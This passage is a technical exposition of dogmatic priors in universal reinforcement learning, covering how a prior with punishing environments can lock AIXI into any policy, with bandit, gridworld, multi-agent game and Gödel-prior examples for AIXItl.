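This limitation disappears when the lifetime is finite, because the agent can then encounter only finitely many histories and a single ε′ works for all of them. Leike and Hutter conclude that for any policy, there is a universal mixture under which that policy's action is the only optimal one after every history it can produce within the lifetime. The policy need not be computable in general, because a finite table can store all its actions before the lifetime ends.

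Eight policies tied in the earlier two-step example with the scrambled actions. Each has its own dogmatic prior, under which it beats the other seven.

In his thesis, Leike states this result for deterministic policies, and the restriction is unavoidable. A policy that randomizes between two actions after the same history can be optimal only if both actions are optimal, so neither can be the only optimal action.

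### A punishing copy of every environment

Leike's thesis also changed the proof of the main theorem. In the 2015 version, the punishing environment copies the mixture ξ, so the class must contain an environment that behaves like ξ on the policy π. The class of lower semicomputable environments does, because its universal mixture is itself lower semicomputable. But many other classes don't contain their own mixtures. For instance, a mixture of two deterministic environments is usually not deterministic, so if an agent considers only deterministic environments, the 2015 construction would produce an environment outside the class.

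The thesis gets around this by punishing one environment at a time. For every environment ν in the class, it defines a copy ρ_ν that behaves just like ν as long as the agent follows π and pays 0 forever once the agent departs from π. It then moves most of each environment's weight to its copy. If ρ is the average of all the copies under the original weights, the new mixture is

ξ′ = εξ + (1 − ε)ρ

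In this example, the agent faces one of two deterministic bandits. In the first, arm A gives a reward of 0.3 and arm B gives 0.9. In the second, A gives 0.5 and B gives 0.1. The original prior assigns each bandit a weight of 0.5, the policy π always pulls A, and ε is 0.01.

| Environment | Weight at the start | Weight after A pays 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First bandit | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Punishing copy of the first | 0.495 | 0.99 |
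| Second bandit | 0.005 | 0 |
| Punishing copy of the second | 0.495 | 0 |

The first pull of A rules out one of the two bandits and that bandit's punishing copy. The agent now knows that B gives a reward of 0.9 unless it is in the remaining bandit's punishing copy. But the remaining bandit and its copy give identical results on arm A, so the odds stay at 99 to 1 in favor of the copy. Trying B is therefore worth 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, while staying with A is worth 0.3. In general, a deviation is worth at most ε under this mixture, slightly more than the ε/(1 + ε) of the 2015 version, and the rest of the proof still holds.

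The example also shows why the prior needs a copy of every environment. If the designer left out the copy of the first bandit, the reward of 0.3 would rule out everything except the first bandit itself, and the agent would switch to B at once. The agent keeps expecting punishment for leaving the policy only because every harmless environment that explains its experience has a punishing copy that explains it equally well.

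The revised proof still requires a class that contains the twins. A class made up only of bandits doesn't contain them, because each arm of a bandit gives reward at a fixed rate, whatever the agent did with the other arms. The construction therefore wouldn't work against a Bayesian agent that considered only bandits. It still works against AIXI when AIXI plays a bandit, because AIXI's class also contains every computable world in which one wrong pull ends all reward.

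## Prediction tasks, decision processes and a gridworld under a dogmatic prior

AIXI considers worlds in which one wrong action ends all reward, even when its actual task is as harmless as guessing the next bit of a sequence. In Leike and Hutter's example of this task, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each right guess and 0 for each wrong one. The guesses don't affect the sequence, so the task contains no traps. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right, for an average reward of 1/3. Under a prior that is dogmatic about π, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, while an agent that flips a coin gets half of them right.

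### One bit in three

Suppose the sequence is all 1s and π guesses 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and so on. With discount weights of 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, the true value of π is about 0.30 just after a correct guess and 0.37 just before one. If ε = 0.01, deviating from π is worth at most 0.0099. The agent therefore keeps guessing 0 at two steps out of three once its estimates are close to the true values.

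A Solomonoff predictor given the same sequence would soon guess 1 at every step. The dogmatic agent sees the same 1s, but they can't rule out the punishing environment, because the agent never guesses 1 when π guesses 0.

The problem disappears if the agent has a constant horizon of one step, meaning it cares only about the next reward. Hutter proved in 2005 that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction in this case. Leike and Hutter remark that such an agent is too "hedonistic" for any threat of hell to deter it.

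When π is about to guess wrong, following it earns no reward at that step. An agent with a horizon longer than one step still has a reason to follow π, because deviating would put the rewards from later correct guesses at risk. With a horizon of one step, those later rewards don't count, so the agent loses almost nothing by deviating.

The agent may still take a while to leave π, because the punishing environment also gives reward 0 at the step where the agent deviates. Applying Laplace's rule to the steps at which π guesses wrong gives an estimate of the delay. After n such steps, the estimated chance that π's guess will be right next time is 1/(n + 2), and the chance that the opposite guess will be right is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The dogmatic agent multiplies the second number by ε/(1 + ε), which is 1/101. The opposite guess is therefore better once n is above 100, at around step 150. The agent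 then guesses 1 and gets a reward, which refutes the punishing environment.

A horizon of three steps would be too long, because π always makes a correct guess within three steps. Following π is then worth about 1/3 per step, while deviating is still worth at most 0.0099. A horizon of one step also makes the agent useless for any task that requires giving up reward now to earn more later.

### Loops in a decision process

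Many such tasks are Markov decision processes (MDPs), environments in which the probability of the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. The percepts are called states, and a table of transition probabilities describes the whole environment. In a partially observable MDP, the environment has a hidden state that follows such a table, and the agent's percepts give only partial information about that state. Learning algorithms for MDPs typically rely on visiting every state many times, as Leike notes, but a dogmatic agent may never do so.

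*AIXIjs* includes a small MDP called the chain, which tests whether an agent can resist an immediate reward. In a version with rewards scaled between 0 and 1, the agent moves around a circuit of six states. The action "forward" takes it to the next state, with a reward of 1 for completing the circuit and 0 otherwise. The action "back" returns it to the first state with a reward of 0.05. Always going forward gives an average reward of about 0.167 per step, more than three times as much as always going back.

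Let π always choose "back", which keeps the agent in a loop at the first state. With weights of 0.9, 0.81 and so on, the circuit has a value of about 0.126 from there, so an ordinary agent that knew the rewards would go forward. The dogmatic agent with ε = 0.01 multiplies this value by 0.0099 and gets about 0.0012, which is less than the 0.05 it gets from staying in the loop, so it stays.

Leike and Hutter conclude that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI in any loop with nonzero expected reward. The designer must choose ε below the lowest value that π has anywhere in the loop, which may be far below the average reward. For example, a 50-step loop that gives a reward of 1 at the end has an average reward of 0.02. But with the same discount weights, the value of π just after that reward is only about 0.0006, because the next reward is far away. An ε of 0.01 might let the agent escape at that point,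 but an ε of 0.0005 would keep it in the loop once its estimates had settled. By the earlier formula, this smaller ε adds at most about 12 bits to any program.

The punishing environment can also be an MDP. If π chooses its action from the current state alone, the designer can copy the original process and add one state, hell, which the agent enters whenever it deviates from π and can never leave. Leike and Hutter point out that the problem therefore affects any Bayesian agent whose class of environments contains such copies, not just AIXI.

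### A robot that stays in its corner

John Aslanides tested a dogmatic prior on a working agent in his thesis, *AIXIjs*. The agent is a simulated robot on a grid of tiles that can move in four directions or stand still. It observes only whether each neighbouring tile is a wall, so it has to step onto any other tile to find out whether that tile is empty, a trap or a dispenser that sometimes gives a large reward.

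The standard grid in the thesis has 10 × 10 tiles and one dispenser, which gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step. Moving or waiting on an empty tile gives a reward of −1 per step. The agent starts in the top left corner, each run lasts 200 steps, and Aslanides averages results over 50 runs. He doesn't mention different settings for the dogmatic agent.

The agent can't compute the best action exactly, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions by simulating possible futures. It simulates 600 futures before each action, looks six steps ahead and multiplies the weight of each successive reward by 0.99. The simulations include changes in the agent's beliefs, so the value estimates can account for the benefit of gaining information.

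For the dogmatic agent, Aslanides built a class of environments and a prior that gave a high probability, though less than 1, to the tiles next to the agent being traps. A trap would give a reward of −5 at every step forever, while waiting gives −1 per step. The real grid contained no traps, but the agent waited in the corner for the whole simulation, which amounts to a total reward of −200 over 200 steps.

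He also ran an agent with an ordinary prior. This agent knew the maze and considered every possible location of the dispenser equally likely. Its total reward varied widely because it found the dispenser early in some runs and late or never in others. An agent that knew the location could earn close to 75 a step once it reached the dispenser.

How likely the agent must think a trap is before waiting becomes better than moving depends on the reward from a safe tile. Suppose it believes the neighbouring tile is a trap with probability p and otherwise holds the dispenser, which is the best case for moving. Moving then has an expected reward of −5p + 75(1 − p) per step and waiting has −1, so waiting is better if p is above 0.95. If a safe tile gave an average of only 5 per step, waiting would be better for p above 0.6. These thresholds are the same for any horizon, because each of the three outcomes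 has the same expected reward at every step.

We can also explain the demonstration's figure of 0.95 in the theorem's terms. If we rescale the rewards so that −5 becomes 0 and 100 becomes 1, waiting has a value of 0.038, a trap 0 and the dispenser 0.762. The trap is then hell, and π is the "lazy" policy of doing nothing. Moving is worth at most 0.762(1 − p), which falls below 0.038 when p rises above 0.95.

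### How the class of models changes exploration

The ordinary agent's behaviour also depends on which environments it considers, even without a hostile prior. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) compared two classes of environments in the same software, with a uniform prior for each.

In the first class, the agent knows the layout of the maze and is unsure only where the dispenser is, so a 10 × 10 grid gives at most 100 possibilities. Once the agent finds the dispenser, it knows there is nothing better elsewhere and stays. In the second class, the agent is also unsure about the layout and treats each tile as independent. When it finds a dispenser, it learns nothing about the remaining tiles, so it may leave to look for a better one. As a result, it explored much more of the grid.

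The two reports of this comparison agree about the effect on exploration but disagree about reward. Aslanides and colleagues write that the agent performed significantly better with the second class because it was less likely to settle for something mediocre. The thesis reports that the agent performed considerably worse with that class because there was more to learn. The thesis's explanation is more plausible for the standard grid, because that grid has only one dispenser and continuing to search after finding it can only waste time.

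More exploration doesn't guarantee that the agent finds the best option. In a 20 × 20 grid, also from Aslanides and colleagues, an agent using the second class explored much of the maze but settled at a poor dispenser in the lower part and never found a better one near the top.

### The limits of a small experiment

The experiment shows that an implemented agent with a real planner can behave as the theorem describes, and that one unfavourable belief is enough to cause this behaviour. It doesn't test the theorem's more surprising claim, that such a prior exists even among those that give every computable environment a positive weight. Aslanides chose a small class of environments by hand, and a designer who can choose both the class and the weights can easily produce the same behaviour.

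A run of 200 steps cannot show that an agent will stay put forever. That conclusion depends on the argument that waiting gives the agent no evidence about the neighbouring tiles.

The planner can also cause poor exploration by itself. It often wastes simulations on plans that go back and forth between the same tiles. Even an agent that knew the true environment earned less than the theoretical optimum, and with very few simulations it never found the dispenser. In another experiment, the Bayesian agent with a uniform prior earned less than two agents that ignored reward and looked for unpredictable percepts. Aslanides could not explain this, and the result was similar when he gave the Bayesian agent's planner 2,000 simulations. Low reward in this software is therefore weak evidence of a bad prior. The evidence is clearer for the dogmatic agent, because with a high enough trap probability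 even a perfect planner would wait.

The planner's randomness could also have helped the agent. AIXI always takes an action with the highest value, but an agent that estimates values from a limited number of random simulations sometimes takes a worse one by mistake. If the agent had stepped onto a neighbouring tile by mistake even once, it would have learned that the tile was safe. An approximate agent may therefore overcome a dogmatic prior that would keep an exact agent from exploring.

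### When a Bayesian agent must learn to act well

For some classes of environments, no choice of positive weights can do lasting damage. Hutter calls a policy "self-optimising" if it is asymptotically optimal in the class. His *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) proves that if a countable class has a self-optimising policy, then the policy that maximises value in a Bayesian mixture over that class is self-optimising too.

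The proof compares the Bayesian policy with a self-optimising one. Define a policy's shortfall in an environment as the best achievable value minus the policy's value. The Bayesian policy has the highest average value under the agent's current weights, so its average shortfall is no larger than that of the self-optimising policy. Shortfalls are never negative, so the true environment μ can contribute at most the whole average. This gives

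shortfall of the Bayesian policy in μ ≤ (average shortfall of the self-optimising policy) / (current weight of μ)

If the average shortfall is 0.0001 and μ has a weight of 0.01, the Bayesian policy is within 0.01 of the optimum. Over time, the average shortfall goes to zero, while the weight of μ stays above some positive bound with probability one. A bad prior can delay convergence by making the weight of μ very small, but it can't prevent convergence.

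The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, because AIXI's class of environments has no self-optimising policy. Suppose that in one world, pulling lever A first gives reward 1 forever and pulling lever B first gives reward 0 forever, whatever the agent does later. In another world, the levers are reversed. An agent that hasn't yet pulled a lever has no policy that is good in both worlds.

Ergodic MDPs have no such irreversible choices. In Hutter's definition, an MDP is ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one. The agent can then recover from any mistake, because it can always return to the state where it made the mistake.

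Hutter shows that this class has self-optimising policies by describing one. For a lifetime of m steps, the agent acts randomly for about m^(2/3) steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the policy that would be optimal if its estimates were exact. In a lifetime of a million steps, the random phase lasts about 10,000 steps, or 1 percent. The error of the estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so it is around 1 percent times a constant that depends on the process. Both losses go to zero as the lifetime grows. By the theorem, the Bayesian agent's average reward also approaches the optimum, even though it isn't programmed to start with a random phase.

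### Why the horizon has to grow

With an endless lifetime and discounted rewards, Hutter's result also requires the effective horizon to grow without limit. Weights of 1/t² meet this condition. A ten-step trial uses up about 51 percent of the remaining weight if it starts at step 10, 9 percent if it starts at step 100 and 1 percent if it starts at step 1,000. With weights of 0.9, 0.81 and so on, the same trial uses up 65 percent whenever it starts. Because this share never shrinks, the agent may have good reason to put off exploring forever.

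The earlier lever problem without a trap shows this. Lever A always pays 0.5, and lever B pays either 1 every time or 0 every time. This time the agent gives probability 0.05 to B paying 1, which is the true case. It can still go back to A if its first pull of B pays nothing.

With weights of 0.9, 0.81 and so on, the next step always carries a tenth of the remaining weight. Pulling B is worth 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.4775, while staying with A is worth 0.5. The calculation is the same at every step, so the agent never pulls B and earns half of what it could. This does not require a hell, and it happens whenever the better case has a probability below 1/11.

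With weights of 1/t², an agent with the same prior pulls B at step 37. It waits until then because the possible loss from one bad pull shrinks faster than the possible gain from all later pulls. A more pessimistic prior makes it wait longer, until about step 2,000 if the probability of the better case is 0.001. As long as that probability is above zero, the agent eventually pulls B.

A growing horizon doesn't help in the same way if the agent also considers hell possible. The loss from a deviation would then be permanent, so it would matter more as the horizon grew, as would the possible gain. Hutter's result excludes this case, because a process with a hell that no action can leave isn't ergodic. An agent that considers only ergodic MDPs gives every punishing copy zero weight.

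As with bandits, the guarantee depends on which environments the agent considers possible as well as on the true one. If the true environment is the six-state chain and the effective horizon grows, a Bayesian agent whose class contains only ergodic MDPs, including the chain, will eventually learn to walk the circuit, whatever positive weights its prior assigns. AIXI can stay at the first state of the same chain forever, because its class also includes the copy with one extra state.

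## Dogmatic priors in agents that model themselves or each other

In the chain with the extra state, as in every punishing environment so far, the wrong action destroys the agent's reward. An agent with beliefs about its own behaviour can avoid an action even if it considers no such world possible. It only has to believe that it would take the action mainly in worlds that offer little reward whatever it does.

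### Actions as evidence

AIXI has no beliefs about what it will do. The environments in its prior specify how percepts depend on actions, and it treats each action as a free input. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls such an agent "decoupled" and contrasts it with an embedded agent, which regards itself as part of the world it predicts. An embedded agent has a prior over universes. A universe λ combines an environment with a policy for the agent, so it assigns probabilities to both the agent's next action and its next percept.

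A decoupled agent changes its weights only when a percept arrives, whereas an embedded agent also changes them when it acts:

w(λ | history, action) = w(λ | history) × λ(action | history) / ρ(action | history)

Here ρ is the weighted average of all the universes. An embedded best response is a policy that maximises expected discounted reward, where ρ gives the probability of each percept after the history and the action. The agent therefore predicts what it will receive as if it had just learned that it took this action. These conditional probabilities are defined only if ρ gives every history and action a probability above zero.

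Suppose an agent has a lifetime of one step, can pull arm A or arm B, and considers two universes possible.

| Universe | Weight | Chance that the agent pulls A | Reward from A | Reward from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Poor | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

A decoupled agent with the same weights values A at 0.15 and B at 0.45, so it pulls B. For the embedded agent, pulling A would raise the weight of the rich universe to 0.99, and pulling B would lower it to 0.01, so it values A at 0.297 and B at 0.009, and pulls A.

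B yields more reward than A in the rich universe and the same reward in the poor one. The embedded agent still avoids B because pulling it would be evidence that the agent is in the poor universe.

If the agent lives longer, these two universes can keep it from pulling B for at most one step. The first reward of 0.3 rules out the poor universe, and the agent then switches to B. To keep it on A, the prior needs more universes in which the agent earns 0.3 from A for a while and first pulls B just as all reward stops. Each of these universes must also outweigh the chance that the agent pulls B at that step in the rich universe. They serve the same purpose as the punishing copies in the earlier construction, although pulling B doesn't cause the loss.

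The example depends on the agent's decision theory as well as its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would most like to learn it had taken. Causal decision theory treats the action as an intervention from outside and updates the weights only on percepts, so a causal agent would pull B here. The paper uses the evidential rule partly because it gives agents new ways to cooperate, and partly because current sequence models also predict by conditioning on actions.

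### Any deterministic policy can be a best response

The paper's Proposition 4.29 states that for any environment with any number of agents, and for any deterministic policies, there are beliefs that put the agents in a kind of equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to that agent's own beliefs, and those beliefs give the true probability to everything that happens while the agents follow their policies. With a single agent, this means that any deterministic policy in any environment is a best response to some beliefs that the agent's experience never contradicts.

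One way to build such beliefs is to combine two universes. The first is the true one, in which the agent always follows its policy π. In the second, the agent acts at random, the percepts are the true ones until it first departs from π, and the reward is 0 from then on. Give the second universe a weight of δ and let δ shrink to zero. (A still smaller amount of noise covers histories that are impossible in both.)

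While the agent follows π, its forecasts approach the truth. But π is deterministic, so any departure from it has probability zero in the first universe. However small δ is, a departure therefore moves all the weight to the second universe, where no action earns a reward. This makes the value of departing 0, which is never more than the value of following π.

This threat is stronger than the one from the dogmatic prior, where the agent could leave π once it expected to earn less than some small ε from it. Here π remains a best response even if it earns nothing, though every other policy then ties with it. But the proposition shows only that suitable beliefs exist, not that they come from a universal prior, so it is weaker evidence about universal priors than the original theorem. It mainly shows that the notion of equilibrium excludes no combination of deterministic policies, which the paper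 calls a "triviality result".

The same holds for decoupled agents, and the paper notes that any embedded agent has a decoupled counterpart that behaves identically. That counterpart is certain of a single environment, which assigns each percept the same probability that ρ assigns it after the action. In the example, it would believe that pulling B makes the world poor. Self-modelling here gives a prior a new way to produce behaviour that was already possible without it.

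*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests that this could make the problem worse. It also proves that a universal prior favouring short programs always creates some dependence between the agent's policy and its environment, because programs for the two can share parts. An embedded universal agent will therefore always treat its actions as evidence about its environment to some extent. That result doesn't show whether departing from a given policy would be evidence of good or bad outcomes, so it doesn't by itself imply that such agents are dogmatic.

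Here too, the paper suggests adding exploration as the remedy. It names Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts for a while as if one randomly drawn hypothesis were true, but leaves open how to adapt the method to agents whose beliefs about themselves and the world depend on each other. It also warns that random exploration could incapacitate the agent. How to explore safely but enough to correct dogmatic beliefs is, according to the paper, an open problem.

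### The grain of truth problem

Beliefs about actions never taken also matter when several agents learn about each other. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the policies the others actually follow. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain as much as ε by changing its policy alone. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of an infinitely repeated game come to play an ε-Nash equilibrium if each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive weight to the others' policies.

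This condition is hard to meet because the other players are Bayesian too, so the class of policies each player considers must contain the best responses to beliefs about that same class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. Suppose each player considers only policies that cooperate until some fixed step, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any prior over this class is also in the class. Adding "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, puts some best responses outside the class.

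AIXI has the same problem. Its class contains only lower semicomputable environments, and AIXI itself is not lower semicomputable, so an environment that contains another AIXI can fall outside the class. The on-policy convergence result then no longer applies.

Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, which programs can query about the likely output of other programs, including those that query the same oracle. A query specifies a program and a probability p, and the oracle answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability above p. The answer must be correct unless the true probability equals p, in which case it may be random. Random answers avoid the paradox of a program that queries the oracle about which output it is more likely to produce and then produces the other. The oracle answers "0" or "1" with equal probability, so the program's two outputs are equally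 likely and either answer is allowed.

The policies that programs can compute with such an oracle include every computable policy and a best response to each lower semicomputable prior over the corresponding class of environments. No ordinary program can compute the oracle exactly, but one can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to it.

That result also covers dogmatic priors. A dogmatic player belongs to the class, and its prior contains a grain of truth. Like the earlier dogmatic agents, it learns to predict what follows from its own policy but can still be wrong about what would follow from other policies.

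### Two dogmatic players

Whether this error can last depends on what the players know about the game. Leike and colleagues show that it can last in matching pennies when neither player knows that it is playing this game, or even that there is another player. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 gets a reward of 1 if the sides match, and player 2 gets 1 if they differ.

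Player 1's prior is dogmatic about repeating heads, heads, tails forever, and player 2's is dogmatic about always playing heads. Player 1 then earns an average reward of 2/3 and player 2 earns 1/3. Each player's estimate of its own average reward eventually settles near the true figure, so a small enough ε in each prior keeps both players on their policies forever. Yet either player could earn 1 every time against the other's fixed sequence. The players never approach a Nash equilibrium, although each predicts its own rewards correctly. The paper concludes that no meaningful convergence result can hold for Bayesian players in unknown environments without further assumptions on the prior.

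It does prove convergence for players whose policies are asymptotically optimal on average, such as those that use Thompson sampling. The multi-agent chapter of Leike's thesis contains the proofs. Even these players generally don't learn what would happen in situations that never arise, so they approach best responses only along the course the game actually takes.

Later work corrected part of the positive result. Leike and colleagues had written that convergence in known repeated games followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues including Leike and Taylor, states that the 2016 paper did not formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem fully correctly. It gives a solution and shows that Bayesian players converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium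 when they know the repeated game. For unknown games, its convergence result again requires Thompson sampling, so the matching pennies example still holds.

### An illustration with the prisoner's dilemma

In matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss. A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows what dogmatic priors can do when both players could gain. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from the literature. Each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0.

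Suppose neither player knows the game, and each has a prior that is dogmatic about always defecting, with ε = 0.01. Each player observes the same thing as if it were playing against a simple program that always defects, so its estimate of the value of defecting settles at 0.2. It estimates the value of cooperating to be at most 0.0099. As long as ε is also below every earlier estimate of the value of defecting, both players defect forever and earn a third of what they would earn if both cooperated.

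Other dogmatic policies give different results:

| Policies in the two priors | Reward per round | Best possible against the other's policy | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.2 | Yes |
| Both always cooperate | 0.6 and 0.6 | 1 and 1 | No |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0 and 1 | 0.2 and 1 | No |

In the first row, the players reach a Nash equilibrium even though both are badly wrong about cooperation. In the second, they do better because their dogmatic priors prevent them from reaching an equilibrium. The outcome in the third row may not last, because the cooperator gets no reward and may eventually abandon its policy, like the agent pulling an arm that never gives a reward.

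A second dogmatic player also makes the problem harder to undo. One forced pull of the better arm was enough for the agent with the two-armed bandit. Here, if an outside operator makes the first player cooperate for one round while the second still defects, the first gets 0, just as it would in hell. It then acts as an ordinary AIXI for its reference mixture, and if it returns to defecting, the reward of 0.2 rules out the punishing environment. But the second player has just earned 1 by defecting and has no reason to stop, and defecting is also the first player's best response to an opponent that keeps defecting. If the operator makes both cooperate in the same round, each gets 0.6, which rules out both punishing environments at once. The players' next actions then depend on their reference mixtures.

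Knowing the payoffs removes the threat of hell, because a player then knows that it can always get at least 0.2 by defecting. If it tries cooperating for a single round, it loses at most that round's reward. With discount weights of 0.9, 0.81 and so on, that round carries a tenth of the remaining weight. If the other player keeps defecting, the trial lowers the first player's value from 0.2 to 0.18. If the other player responds by cooperating for as long as the first one does, the value rises to 0.54. The trial is worthwhile if this response has a probability above 1/18.

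A player with a less optimistic prior still defects forever, which is consistent with the convergence theorem because mutual defection is an equilibrium. Knowing the game limits how wrong a player can be about what it would lose by trying cooperation, but doesn't ensure that it tries.

The prior can also determine whether embedded agents cooperate or defect, even when they know the payoffs. In an example from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, two identical embedded agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and care only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent gives prior weight α to the other being an exact copy of itself and 1 − α to the other having an independently drawn policy.

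With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy, because its own cooperation is then good enough evidence that the other will cooperate. Until then, both defect. Each round of matching moves makes a copy more likely, because an independent policy might have moved differently. Let m be the probability that an independently drawn policy would keep defecting forever against a defector. The agents eventually switch to permanent cooperation if α is above m/(1 + m), and otherwise defect forever. For example, when α = 0.2, they eventually cooperate if m is 0.1 but not if m is 0.3.

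## The Gödel prior, under which an agent that relies on proofs can verify nothing

The agents that modelled themselves or each other could compute without limit, but an agent that runs on an actual computer can't. One way of building such a limited agent makes it vulnerable to another kind of bad UTM. Under the Gödel prior, AIXItl, a computable agent that Hutter derived from AIXI, can't verify a single program and so never acts. The prior causes this by making a simple fact about the machine unprovable, without changing the weights on environments.

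### Why AIXI needs an approximation

Leike proves that no program computes AIXI's policy, whichever UTM defines the prior. Suppose some program did. An environment could then run it alongside the agent, give reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and give reward 1 forever after the first different action. AIXI would get no reward there, so by on-policy convergence its estimate of its own value would approach zero. But the environment would be computable and deterministic, so its weight could never fall below its prior weight, say one in a billion. The value of a different action would therefore always be at least a billionth. Once AIXI's estimate for its own policy fell below that, AIXI would have to take a different action, contradicting the assumption that the program computes its policy.

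### How AIXItl chooses an action

AIXItl is named for two limits, a computing time t and a program length l. Every program of at most l bits is a candidate for controlling the agent. After each history, a candidate outputs an action and a number, the value it claims its policy will earn from then on in the mixture ξ.

AIXItl follows the candidate with the highest claim, so a worthless program could win by always claiming 1. To prevent this, AIXItl admits only programs that provably never overstate their value. For a program p with policy π, the condition is

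claim of p after h ≤ value of π in ξ after h, for every history h of any length

Leike calls this the verification condition and writes it VA(p). We can call a program that meets it honest. A third limit, n, applies to the length of the proofs, and the algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Before the first action, go through all proofs of length at most n. Whenever one of them proves VA(p) for a program p of at most l bits, add p to the list of verified programs.
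2. At each step of the agent's life, give the history so far to every verified program and run each for at most t computing steps.
3. Take the action of the program with the highest claim.

In Hutter's version, if a program runs out of time, its claimed value is set to 0. Because control can pass from one program to another at any step, each program must be able to continue after actions it would not have output itself.

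Suppose that four candidates make these claims at some step:

| Candidate | Value of its policy in ξ | Claim | Proof of honesty within length n? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | Yes |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | Yes |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | No, the shortest proof is too long |
| D | 0.1 | 0.9 | No, the claim is false |

AIXItl follows A. Requiring proofs protects it from D, but it also passes over B, whose claimed value is too low, and C, whose claimed value it can't verify. It never selects a program for the quality of its actions alone.

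On an ordinary machine, some programs always pass if n and l are large enough. A program that claims 0 after every history is honest because no value is negative. More useful programs approximate the mixture from below for a fixed number of computing steps and claim only the reward they have found so far. Longer approximations bring the claims as close as we like to the best achievable value. (For this purpose, Hutter leaves out the division by the mixture's probability of the history. That probability is the same for all candidates, so it doesn't affect which one wins.)

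According to Leike, AIXItl aims to perform at least as well as the best agent within time limit t and program length limit l that a proof of length n can verify. Its initial search takes time of order n × 2^n, and each action after that takes time of order t × 2^l, according to *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003). With a proof limit of 1,000 bits, the agent must check about 10^301 strings before it does anything. With l = 30 and t = 1,000, each action then takes about a trillion computing steps.

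### What arithmetic can't prove about itself

AIXItl needs a formal system for its proofs, consisting of axioms and rules for deriving further statements. Leike uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. They describe counting, addition and multiplication, and include induction, the principle that a property holds for all numbers if it holds for 0 and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by the rules, so a program can check it.

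Statements in PA are only about numbers, but a number can encode the text of a program or the complete record of a computation. "Program p halts" can therefore be expressed in PA as the statement that a number with certain arithmetical properties exists. If p halts, PA has a proof of this statement, which can be constructed from the steps of the computation. If p runs forever, PA may or may not have a proof that it does.

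A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. The same holds for every consistent system that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list.

To prove the theorem, Gödel constructed a statement G that is true exactly when PA has no proof of G. If PA proved G, it would also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that G is false, which would make PA inconsistent. So a consistent PA can't prove G. PA can formalize this argument, which means it proves "if PA is consistent, then G". If PA also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent PA can't do.

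We can restate the theorem using a program q that derives the consequences of PA one after another and halts if it finds a contradiction. If PA is consistent, as mathematicians almost universally believe, q runs forever, but PA can't prove that it does.

### A machine that searches for a contradiction

Leike uses q to build a machine U′ from an ordinary UTM U. When U′ runs a program p at step k of the agent's life, it first runs q for k computing steps. If q halts within those steps, U′ outputs 2 as the program's claimed value. It then runs p as U would.

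Since q never halts, U′ never outputs the extra 2, and every program produces the same results on U′ as on U. U′ is therefore universal. But the 2 is an impossible claim, because no value is above 1, and this is enough to block every proof of honesty:

1. PA proves that if q ever halts, every program on U′ claims a value of 2 at some step.
2. PA proves that no policy has a value above 1.
3. So PA proves that if q halts, no program is honest.
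4. Turning this around, PA proves that if any program is honest, q never halts.
5. If PA also proved VA(p) for some program p, it would prove that q never halts, and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, it can't.

The list of verified programs is therefore empty for all values of t, l and n. The theorem assumes that PA is consistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so it would "verify" every program, including D in the table.

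Even the program that always claims 0 can't be verified. On U′ it claims 0 at every step, and PA can prove this for any given step, since the proof only requires running q for a finite number of steps and checking that it hasn't halted. But PA can't prove it for all steps at once, which is what a proof of VA(p) would require.

The argument relies on U′ running the candidate programs. If AIXItl ran its candidates on U and used U′ only to define the mixture, the program that always claims 0 would pass again, because its output would be provably 0 and no value is negative. The failure therefore depends on the machine that interprets the agent's own programs, which in this construction also defines the prior.

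### The same beliefs in a different description

A program has the same length and output on U and U′, so every environment keeps the same weight. The mixture and the set of policies optimal in it are therefore unchanged. AIXI performs as well with U′ as with U, and a Solomonoff predictor makes no additional errors. According to Leike, running U's programs on U′ takes zero extra bits, whereas running them on the machine behind the indifference prior takes m.

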